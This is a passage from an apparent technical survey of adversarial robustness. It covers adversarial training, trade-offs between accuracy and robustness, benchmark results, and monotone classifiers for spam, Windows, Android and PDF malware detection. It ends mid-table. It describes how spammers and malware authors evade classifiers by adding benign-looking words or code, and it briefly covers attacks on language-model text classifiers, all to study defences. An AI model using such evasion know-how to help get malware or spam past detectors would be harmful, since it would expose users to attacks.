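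One reason is the same misleading gradient that made the rebuilt photographs look robust. Tsilivis and colleagues note that researchers had previously seen this problem mainly in failed defences that added random steps or steps without a usable gradient. Rounding colour values is a step of the second kind. If a defence rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 32, most tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. But rounding greatly enlarges a few small changes. Raising a value from 47 to 49, for example, raises the rounded value from 32 to 64.

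A cleaning step also has to preserve the features the classifier needs. If an adversarial change adds useful features of another class, a step that preserves such features will tend to preserve the change too. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that random flips, crops and colour shifts undid most changes that exploited flaws in one network, but few of the changes made by the usual attack, even though nobody had adapted that attack to the flips, crops and shifts.

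### When non-robust features mislead without an attacker

Suppressing non-robust features does not always reduce accuracy. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues also studied the 2,140 unaltered photographs that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly. They call these photographs jammed because they attribute the ordinary network's mistakes to non-robust features.

Low-pass filtering at a radius of 50 raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed photographs from zero to 31.8%. Part of this gain may be due to how the researchers chose the photographs. The network had misclassified all of them, so changing its answers could raise its accuracy but not lower it. Filtering the photographs that both networks had misclassified would show how much of the gain to expect by chance.

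Filtering every photograph would still do more harm than good. It would correct about 680 jammed photographs but spoil about 4,900 of the 33,071 that both networks had classified correctly. To make up the difference, the filter would have to correct more than 40% of the 9,787 photographs that both networks got wrong. That percentage does not account for the photographs that only the ordinary network got right.

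The misleading patterns also seem to depend on the rest of the image. Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of jammed photographs with the low frequencies of photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the combined image the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. A defender therefore cannot collect the misleading patterns from some photographs and subtract them from others.

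Slightly cropping the photographs did not solve the problem either. When the researchers removed 2% at the edges and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 photographs were no longer jammed, but 873 others became jammed. The affected photographs also varied between networks. For two networks with different architectures, typically less than 15% of the photographs jammed for at least one were jammed for both.

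A system that always chose the right network for each photograph would raise accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4%, but it is hard to know which network to trust without knowing the true class. On the jammed photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 was on average more confident in its wrong answers (51.7%) than the adversarially trained one was in its right answers (46.4%). With a vision transformer, the ordinary version averaged 50.4% confidence in its wrong answers and the adversarially trained version 70.1% in its right answers, so comparing confidence might work better for transformers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the transformers had also been trained differently, which could account for the reversal.

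## What does adversarial training do with non-robust features, and what does it cost?

Deleting a feature requires identifying it first, and nobody has a list of the non-robust features in photographs. Adversarial training instead uses a threat model and a simulated attacker that changes each training example in the most damaging way the threat model allows. The classifier learns from the changed examples. Relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss, so training reduces the weight on that feature, sometimes to zero.

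### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ (theta) with the lowest average loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest value of

average over all examples of [ highest L(x + δ, y; θ) over all allowed δ ]

L is the loss on an input with class y, and δ is the attacker's change to the input x. Because the highest loss is taken inside the average, the attacker can choose a different change for each example. For a neural network, one round of training usually works like this:

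1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Shift each example several times in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the total change within the limit.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples, using their correct labels.
4. Take a new batch and calculate new changes, because the old ones were designed for the old weights.

Step 2 finds a damaging change, though not always the worst one. It also makes training slow. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps for each adjustment of the weights, so each adjustment took about eight gradient calculations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by 8% to 25% by starting with ordinary training and switching later. The resulting networks were at least about as robust as those trained adversarially throughout,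 and had higher standard accuracy. Since networks tend to pick up non-robust features in ordinary training, this suggests that adversarial training can also displace those a network already uses.

A simple case shows why the weights on these features fall. Suppose a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight. One feature favours the correct class by m on average, and the attacker can shift it by ε. Under attack, its average contribution per unit of weight falls from m to m − ε. If ε is larger than m, this contribution is negative, so the best weight is zero.

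### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. It has the same structure as the model Tramèr and Boneh used to compare attackers, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and, in their version, matches the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean of η (eta) in the direction of the class and a variance of 1.

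With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature alone points to the correct class only 51.2% of the time. Their average also has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. That mean is three standard deviations above zero, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time.

If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, the mean of the weak features moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of their average drops to 0.13%. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses only its sign is still 95% accurate. By the rule above, each weak feature's contribution falls from 0.03 to −0.03, while the strong feature's falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Adversarial training therefore keeps the strong feature and drops the weak ones, which lowers standard accuracy by almost five percentage points.

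Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

against an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η or more. Here δ is the classifier's error rate, not a change to the input. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19 times the error rate:

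| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.87% | 2.5% |

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. On unaltered data, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and an accurate classifier has to follow the weak features on those inputs. When an attacker reverses the weak features, they disagree with the strong feature on the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell these disagreements from the natural ones. If it follows the strong feature in a share q of all disagreements, it loses 0.05q of standard accuracy and gains 0.95q of robust accuracy, which is 19 times as much.

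More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method determines which side of the trade-off a classifier ends up on. They analysed a support vector machine on data whose weak features were slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 for 10,000 features). Ordinary training gives it a standard accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both, even against shifts of almost 1.

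They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put some weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the digit, whereas adversarial training gave them none. When they kept only the pixels that correlated relatively well with the digit, ordinary training produced a robust classifier too. As they added more pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

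In this case, deleting features worked, and correlation was a good guide to which ones to delete. The attacker could shift every pixel by the same small amount, so the weakly correlated pixels were the easiest to reverse. In the PDF malware that Tong and colleagues studied, correlation was not a good guide because some highly predictive features were easy to change.

### When the attacker and the data measure distance differently

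Ilyas and colleagues used a second model, in which a feature is fragile because it varies little within each class. The inputs of one class form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre μ (mu), and those of the other class form an identical cloud around −μ. The classifier estimates the centre and the variances, then picks the class that makes the input more probable. With two uncorrelated features that have variances v₁ and v₂, it uses the sign of

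x₁μ₁/v₁ + x₂μ₂/v₂

A feature with a small variance gets a large weight because even a small difference in its value is informative. In effect, the classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data. A shift of 0.3 is about one standard deviation for a feature with variance 0.1, but only about a fifth of one for a feature with variance 1.9. The attacker's limit is on straight-line distance, so both shifts count equally against it. The attacker can therefore do the most damage by changing the feature with the small variance.

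To measure the resulting vulnerability, Ilyas and colleagues gave the attacker a penalty for larger changes instead of a fixed limit. For d uncorrelated features with variances v_i, the attack raises the average loss, apart from a constant factor, by

Σ (1 + 1/(C · v_i − 1))² − d

C sets how steep the penalty is, and it has to be larger than one divided by the smallest variance. The loss here measures how improbable the attacked input is under the fitted distribution, so the formula does not give an error rate. With C = 20 and two features, the results are:

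- Variances 1 and 1: (20/19)² + (20/19)² − 2 ≈ 0.22
- Variances 1.9 and 0.1: (38/37)² + (2/1)² − 2 ≈ 3.05

The total variance is 2 in both cases, but the uneven cloud is about 14 times as vulnerable. Almost all of the difference comes from the narrow direction, where the attack doubles an input's distance from the centre. In the wide direction, the attack increases that distance by less than 3%. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when all the variances are equal. The classifier's measure of distance is then proportional to the attacker's.

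Robust training leaves the estimated centre unchanged but replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ (lambda) gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. With λ = 10, which corresponds to changes with a typical size of about 0.2, the variances 1.9 and 0.1 become about 2.10 and 0.26. If the two classes are equally far apart in both features, the narrow feature's weight falls from 19 times that of the wide one to eight times. Adversarial training does not drop the fragile feature here, as it does in the other model, but makes the classifier less sensitive to it. The formula holds for sufficiently weak attacks, and for an attacker whose changes are limited in average size rather than one by one.

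### Fewer features, less superposition

Gorton and Lewis found signs of reduced superposition in adversarially trained networks but did not explain them. One possible explanation is that adversarial training drops features, so the network has fewer to represent and should need less superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) tested this explanation with the same kind of small network that Gorton and Lewis had used to compress and reconstruct 100 features.

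Elimadi decided in advance which features would be robust, multiplying the values of 30 robust features by 6 and those of the other 70, the non-robust ones, by 0.2. Adversarial training used an equal mix of unaltered and attacked inputs. Elimadi repeated the experiment with features that were present 10%, 12%, 20% and 22% of the time.

Each time, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two lowest frequencies, a normally trained network dropped none, so lack of space cannot explain the result. The remaining features also interfered less with one another, often because they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

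The clean split results largely from the experiment's design. The attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input size, or roughly 1 in this dataset. This is about five times the largest possible value of a non-robust feature but only a sixth of the largest value of a robust one. Dropping the small features also adds very little to the reconstruction error. Because the network has no classes, "non-robust" here means small and easily outweighed by the attacker's change, rather than correlated with a class in a way an attacker can reverse. Elimadi acknowledges that the dataset only approximates the usual definition and that the explanation still needs testing on full-sized networks.

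### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off exists because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, a classifier could do without the weak features and lose no accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example of a case with no trade-off. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses both features and is accurate but easy to fool. Robust training produces one that uses only the robust feature and is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Non-robust features therefore force a trade-off only when they contain information about the class that the robust features lack.

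Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that classifying photographs does not require a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each dataset, they looked for the two closest images with different classes.

| Dataset | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual limit on the attacker |
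|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. The closest pairs of images from different classes are at least three times as far apart as the attacker can move an image. For example, an attacked CIFAR-10 test photograph stays at least 0.189 away from every training photograph of another class.

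They proved that if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands any change of up to r. This classifier picks the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. They pointed out that the data in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated this way, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the bell-shaped distributions of the weak features overlap.

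The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not that anyone can train it. Constructing it requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a few of them. A new photograph of a dog can be far from every cat in the training set and even farther from every dog. Separation is also a weak condition. Even if the labels were random, most photographs would be far from those with a different label, because few photographs are nearly identical. The measurements therefore rule out overlapping classes as one reason for a trade-off, but do not show that robust features contain enough information to classify new photographs.

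Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified about 93% of its training photographs correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified 99.8% of the training photographs and 83.5% of new ones correctly, while an ordinary network classified 93.8% of new ones correctly.

If poor generalisation is the problem, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tested one of these, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output near each training image. On images of house numbers, adding dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had a standard accuracy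 of 96.7%, so more than half of the loss in standard accuracy remained. On CIFAR-10, the best version with dropout had a robust accuracy of 52.3%, but its standard accuracy was still nine points below that of an ordinary network. The robust accuracies were measured with a ten-step gradient attack, and a stronger attack might lower them.

More training data is another remedy. A 2019 network listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, was trained partly on unlabelled photographs and reached 59.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is well above the results of Yang and colleagues, although the networks differed in other ways too.

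The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the attacked images acted as extra examples. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. Ordinary networks gained more from the additional images than robust networks did, at least over the range tested, which suggests that a lack of data is not the only reason robust networks are less accurate. This fits the view that ordinary networks get some of their information from features that robust networks cannot use.

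### How robust are image classifiers now?

RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that showed networks trained on rebuilt photographs to be less robust than they had seemed. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained classifiers in RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust classifier for each test. The last column shows how much standard accuracy all the robust classifiers in that test lost on average, compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture.

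| Images and limit | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. About half of the comparisons use an ordinary classifier with a similar architecture, because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. If only exact matches are counted, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, and the other averages change by less than one point. The best ordinary classifiers can also differ from the robust ones in architecture and training data, so comparing against them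 overstates the accuracy lost by making a classifier robust.

The newest classifier in the comparison dates from 2024, so the table may not reflect later progress. But Reznik and colleagues still used ImageNet classifiers at about this level in a November 2026 study. One of these classifiers had a robust accuracy of 61.7% under a 100-step gradient attack and 60.1% under AutoAttack. This small difference suggests that its robustness is real and not the result of uninformative gradients.

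The gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed. The average robust ImageNet classifier published in 2019 had a standard accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary classifier of the time. For those published in 2024, the average was 77.4% and the gap was under 14 points. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' view that poor training methods caused much of the loss, though better architectures probably contributed too.

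One robust ImageNet classifier beat the ordinary version of its architecture by 0.39 points. Some of Bunzel's results for ordinary ImageNet classifiers come from an original training recipe that researchers have since improved, so this lead may disappear against a classifier trained with a newer recipe. No robust classifier matched the best ordinary one on any of the four tests. The trade-off is therefore smaller than it once seemed, but nobody has removed it on these benchmarks.

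### Does scale help?

Larger models may have room to learn robust features without giving up as much accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a steady improvement with size, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the attack success rate, in per cent, with the formula

141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has a success rate about 13 points lower. But the average covers random changes, masks laid over the image, and collections of corrupted or unusual pictures. None of these involves searching for the worst change to a particular image, so the result is only weak evidence about features that only a deliberate attacker would reverse.

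*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested an attack on text classifiers built from language models of different sizes. The researchers trained each model adversarially until the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time, while accuracy without an attack stayed within two points of its starting value. They then compared how much computing power this took for each model, including the search for adversarial examples.

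The computing power needed to defend a model grew in proportion to model size raised to the power of 0.35 for film reviews and 0.40 for a password-matching task, so a model ten times as large would need only about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much. These estimates are uncertain, with a range of 0.15 to 0.54 for the film-review exponent, but they suggest that the computing power needed grows more slowly than the model, at least when the attack used in training is strong enough.

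### Robust only to the changes in training

When the researchers trained the models against a weaker attack instead, one that used random pieces of text, no model of any size reached the 10% target.

The two mathematical models explain why protection can be so narrow. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes a classifier rely only on the strong feature, so an attacker who can reverse that feature defeats the classifier, as in Tramèr and Boneh's comparison. In the two-cloud model, training against changes limited by straight-line distance makes the classifier's measure of distance more like the attacker's, so a different limit would favour different features.

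The same problem appears with real images. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 classifiers under several norms, which are different ways of measuring the size of a change, and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A single robust accuracy figure can therefore mislead if the attacker can choose the kind of change. Yang and colleagues add that limits on pixel distance cover only a small part of the attacks possible in practice.

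### When does adversarial training help malware detectors?

For malware, the simulated attacker must also make only changes that leave a working program. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) built a framework called Rubik to study how the data, the features, the type of classifier and the settings of adversarial training affect Android malware detectors. They varied each of these and tested the detectors with realistic attacks.

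The results depended heavily on the type of classifier. A linear detector has only one weight for each feature, so adjusting those weights to resist a new attack can undo what the detector learned from an earlier one. A more flexible detector can treat a feature differently depending on which others are present, so it can more easily resist both attacks.

Adversarial training worked better with short feature lists in which most features have a value than with long lists in which most are absent, if the classifier and the simulated attacks suited the features. A long list allows many combinations that no training example covers, and an attacker can search these for weak spots. Shortening the list can therefore help for reasons unrelated to removing manipulable features, although deleting entries from a long list might not have the same effect.

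Bostani and colleagues also found that robustness depended mainly on how well the features matched the attacks, and less on how smoothly the detector's output changed. Yang and colleagues had emphasised smoothness for images, where an attacker can make changes as small as they like. An app either has a permission or does not, so an attacker cannot make the small changes to it that smoothness protects against.

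The proportion of altered examples in the training data largely determined the balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered apps. Training on examples that correspond to working apps helped preserve this accuracy but improved robustness only under some conditions. Tong and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with PDF malware. Keeping conserved features fixed during retraining helped two detectors a great deal but gave no added benefit to a third.

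Bostani and colleagues warn that a detector's robust accuracy after adversarial training can be misleading on its own. Suppose training raises the share of altered malware that one detector catches from 65% to 70%, and raises another's from 10% to 60%. The first detector is more robust, but training improved the second far more. Bostani and colleagues also caution against assuming that an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector is always the most dangerous. An attack designed with full knowledge of the feature list may still ignore what is possible in a real app, so a detector that withstands it may fail against a less informed attacker who changes the app itself.

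## Can a classifier use manipulable features and still resist manipulation?

Engineers can keep a feature and still stop attackers from exploiting it by limiting how it affects the score. If attackers can add content to a file but cannot remove any, the detector only needs a score that never falls when content is added.

Suppose a detector flags any file that scores at least 1. A malicious file has one suspicious feature worth +3, and the attacker adds three features typical of benign files, worth −1 each. A detector that adds up the values scores the altered file 0 and misses it. A detector that uses only the highest value still scores it 3 and flags it, no matter how many benign features the attacker adds.

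Taking the maximum is not the only solution. If the benign features were worth 0 instead of −1, the sum would also stay at 3. Both versions are monotone classifiers, whose score can never fall when feature values rise. In symbols, if no value in the list x′ is lower than the matching value in x, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The disadvantage is that benign features no longer count in a file's favour. A harmless file that contains the +3 clue causes a false alarm in both versions, even if everything else about it looks ordinary.

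### Good words in spam

Spammers were already exploiting sums in the early 2000s by adding words typical of legitimate email. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this worked against two common types of filter. One of them, naive Bayes, gives an email the score

log( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + Σ log( P(X_i | spam) / P(X_i | legitimate) )

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each X_i is a feature, usually the presence or absence of a word, and the sum combines the evidence from all the features. A word that appears in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate email contributes log(0.25), or about −1.4. The other type, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up weights, but training sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible.

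Lowd and Meek trained both filters on emails that Hotmail users had labelled, using almost 290,000 features. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate email, a high rate that they attributed partly to labelling mistakes. They rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words with a total weight of −1 would therefore get about half of the blocked spam through.

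An attacker who could only guess which words would make a message look legitimate had to add about 112 words to get spam past a naive Bayes filter and 149 to get it past a maximum entropy filter. With feedback from the filter, 30 words were enough for either. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them.

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single feature could move the median message more than halfway to the threshold. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests, but a retrained filter still has negative weights that attackers can find.

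### A malware detector without negative evidence

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues applied the monotone approach to Windows malware. They assessed whether an attacker could easily switch each feature on or off, and dropped those that were easy to switch both ways, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

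They had to redefine some of the remaining features so that cheap changes could only raise them:

- Attackers can easily remove a digital signature but can hardly obtain one from a trusted company. The feature is therefore 1 if the trusted signature is missing.
- Attackers can switch from one packer to another, so a single feature records whether a program uses any packer.
- Attackers can load the same library either when the program starts or while it runs, so one feature covers both.
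- Counts of file operations became a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

They trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, on data from 1.1 million programs collected between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, with a 1.0% false alarm rate. An ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6%, with a 0.9% false alarm rate.

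Incer and colleagues call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the monotone detector also had fewer features, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from the constraint and how much from deleting features. They also did not test any attacks. Their guarantee depends on their judgement of which changes are easy for an attacker to make, and they accept that an attacker could find another way to do what an imported function does.

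Combining the monotone detector with an ordinary one, and flagging a program if either did, recovered most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and easy changes could not hide those programs. An attacker could still hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary detector caught.

Microsoft also describes monotone models as resistant to added clean features, and notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features instead.

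### When does monotonicity guarantee robustness?

In August 2025, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gave this reasoning a general form. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write

P ≤_M P′

if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ with transformations from M, using as many as needed. Some pairs of programs are unrelated in this ordering, because the attacker cannot get from either one to the other. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ that the attacker can reach from P.

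The feature mapping φ turns a program into its list of feature values, the classifier f gives that list a score, and the detector flags scores of at least τ (tau). The proof that a monotone mapping and a monotone classifier are together robust takes three steps:

1. Suppose P ≤_M P′. A monotone mapping is one that no allowed transformation can lower, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) for every feature.
2. A monotone classifier then gives f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).
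3. If f(φ(P)) was at least τ, f(φ(P′)) is too, so the detector still flags the altered program.

Both conditions matter. Suppose a feature is the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value, and a monotone classifier treats a high share as suspicious. An attacker could lower the share, and therefore the file's score, by adding bytes with other values, without removing anything.

The paper also proves the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. The detector's decision can serve as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No allowed transformation can change a 1 to a 0, so the feature is monotone, and so is a classifier that reports it. The published proof orders programs by their scores instead, which needs a slightly stronger assumption, because a transformation can lower a robust detector's score without taking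 it below the threshold. Because the converse holds, restricting the search to monotone features excludes no robust detector. But the construction starts from a robust detector, so it does not help engineers find the features.

### Forty features against thousands

The researchers tested the theory on Windows programs using EMBER, which has several thousand features, and a smaller set of 40 features they picked because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to change or to reduce. The 40 included the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs of tampering such as a removed signature.

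Each classifier was trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs, then tested with eight automated attacks, limited to 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious programs it had caught. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, and "withstood" is the share of the 200 programs that the classifier still caught after every attack.

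| Classifier | Ranking, 40 features | Ranking, EMBER | Withstood, 40 features | Withstood, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |

With the 40 features, the monotone classifiers withstood every attack, as the theorem guarantees, but they were much worse at separating malware from benign programs. The ordinary boosted trees already withstood 99.0% of attacks, so the constraint raised measured robustness by one percentage point but lowered ranking performance by 16 points. The theorem also covers untested attacks, provided the researchers were right about what attackers can change.

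With EMBER, the monotone classifiers were slightly less robust than the ordinary ones because many of its features are not monotone, and a monotone classifier can't compensate for unsuitable features.

The researchers also used 1,033 example attacks to select features automatically. They kept only the EMBER features whose values no example attack had lowered, and the resulting detectors withstood every test attack. The random forest's ranking score fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%, so removing features worked well here. However, the example and test attacks seem to have come from the same software package, so an unfamiliar attack might lower some of the remaining features.

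Their other method, ERDALT, combines features before a monotone network uses them. Suppose an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one, much as a spammer can replace "money" with "cash". Neither call's count is safe by itself, but the sum of the two does not change. ERDALT learns such combinations. Write δ for the change that one transformation makes to the feature list. ERDALT trains a linear layer L so that no output of L(δ) is negative for any δ in the examples. After a series of transformations,

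L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … ≥ 0

The monotone network's inputs therefore cannot fall, so its score cannot fall either. This guarantee holds only if the set of possible changes is finite and fully known during training. Trained on the 1,033 examples alone, ERDALT withstood attacks on 96.0% of the programs, with a ranking of 93.0%. Without the linear layer, the same monotone network withstood attacks on 71.5% of them.

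### MalSets and Android apps

In November 2026, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, introduced MalSets, a monotone detector that loses less accuracy than earlier ones. It scores an app as follows:

1. A general text model turns each feature of the app, such as the name of a permission, into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network reduces each list to 200 numbers, called channels.
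3. For each channel, the detector keeps the highest value that any of the app's features produced.
4. It multiplies these 200 values by weights that cannot be negative and adds them up.

If S is the app's set of features and o is the set that the attacker adds, step 3 gives

r(S ∪ o) = max( r(S), r(o) ) ≥ r(S)

for every channel. Suppose there are only two channels, with weights 1 and 2, and the app's highest values are 3 and 1. The score is 3 + 2 = 5. An added feature with the values 1 and 0.5 changes nothing. One with the values 0 and 2 raises the second channel to 2 and the score to 7.

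Earlier monotone networks restricted every layer. MalSets restricts only step 4, so the network in step 2 can learn without that restriction. The text model also lets MalSets use names that did not exist during training, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with labels for 400 new apps, chosen mostly because the detector was unsure about them. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

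They tested five families of attack, in which the attacker could add as many as 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. In two, the attacker chose the code at random, with or without knowledge of the detector's features. In two others, the attacker could query the detector, and in the last, from Pierazzi and colleagues, the attacker had full knowledge of it. The researchers calculated the effect of each addition from stored feature lists.

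| Detector | F1 score without attack | F1 score with all malware attacked | Success rate of the fully informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | 37.5% | 17.4% | 100% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector without attack | 43.6% | 32.3% | 100% |
| MalSets without the restriction on weights | 48.1% | 36.7% | 96.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0% |
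| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% |

For the middle column, the attacked apps were also available for the monthly updates, so detectors could learn from them. For the last column, those apps were not available for the updates.

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, as its design guarantees. Without an attack, its F1 score was about ten points lower than that of the version whose weights could be negative. It was also lower than DRMD's, but higher than DeepDrebin's. Under attack, MalSets scored less than two points higher than the unrestricted version. This gap grew to about eight points when attackers kept adding code until the altered apps were unlikely to be selected for labelling.

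The unrestricted version also shows why the maximum is not enough by itself. In DeepDrebin, the attack reduced the share of active malware channels from 28% to 13%. With the maximum, these channels did not change, but the attack raised the share of active benign channels from 63% to 71%, and their negative weights lowered the score. A version that used sums of non-negative values instead of the maximum, with non-negative weights, also withstood every attack, with an F1 score of 36.3%.

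The choice of features affects how well a monotone detector performs because it must score a benign app at least as high as any malicious app whose features the benign app contains. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, 32% of malicious apps had features that all appeared in a single benign app. With every feature included, only 3% did. Deleting features can therefore make a monotone detector worse by erasing the differences between malicious and benign apps. But a fixed list of 100,000 features gave an F1 score of 38.6%, so the text model was not essential for this measure.

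MalSets assumes that attackers only add content. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove features or disguise code, but leave both outside their threat model. Monotonicity also doesn't protect the training data. If someone adds malicious features to benign apps that later become training examples, the detector may learn to ignore those features.

### When attackers can also delete

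Xu and colleagues' attacks on PDF detectors both added and deleted content. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, therefore trained neural networks to withstand both kinds of change. A PDF is a tree of objects, and in their data the root had up to 42 branches directly under it. They limited how many of these branches an attacker could change, but not how much could change within each one. For example, the branch that holds the pages has 1,195 features, which allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations.

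Nobody can test that many files, so they calculated limits on the network's output. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2a − 3b + 1, and the attacker can set a and b to any value between 0 and 1. The unit's output must then lie between −2 and 3. They carried such ranges through every layer to get a lower limit on the malice score for all allowed changes. If this limit is above the threshold, no allowed change can hide the file. The lowest score an attacker can actually reach may be higher than the limit, so a file whose limit falls below the threshold may still be impossible to hide. During training, they minimised the sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss within these limits.

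The table gives the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which the guarantee holds. The monotone detector consists of 1,000 decision trees.

| Detector | False alarms | Deletion in one branch | Deletion in two branches | Insertion in one branch | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
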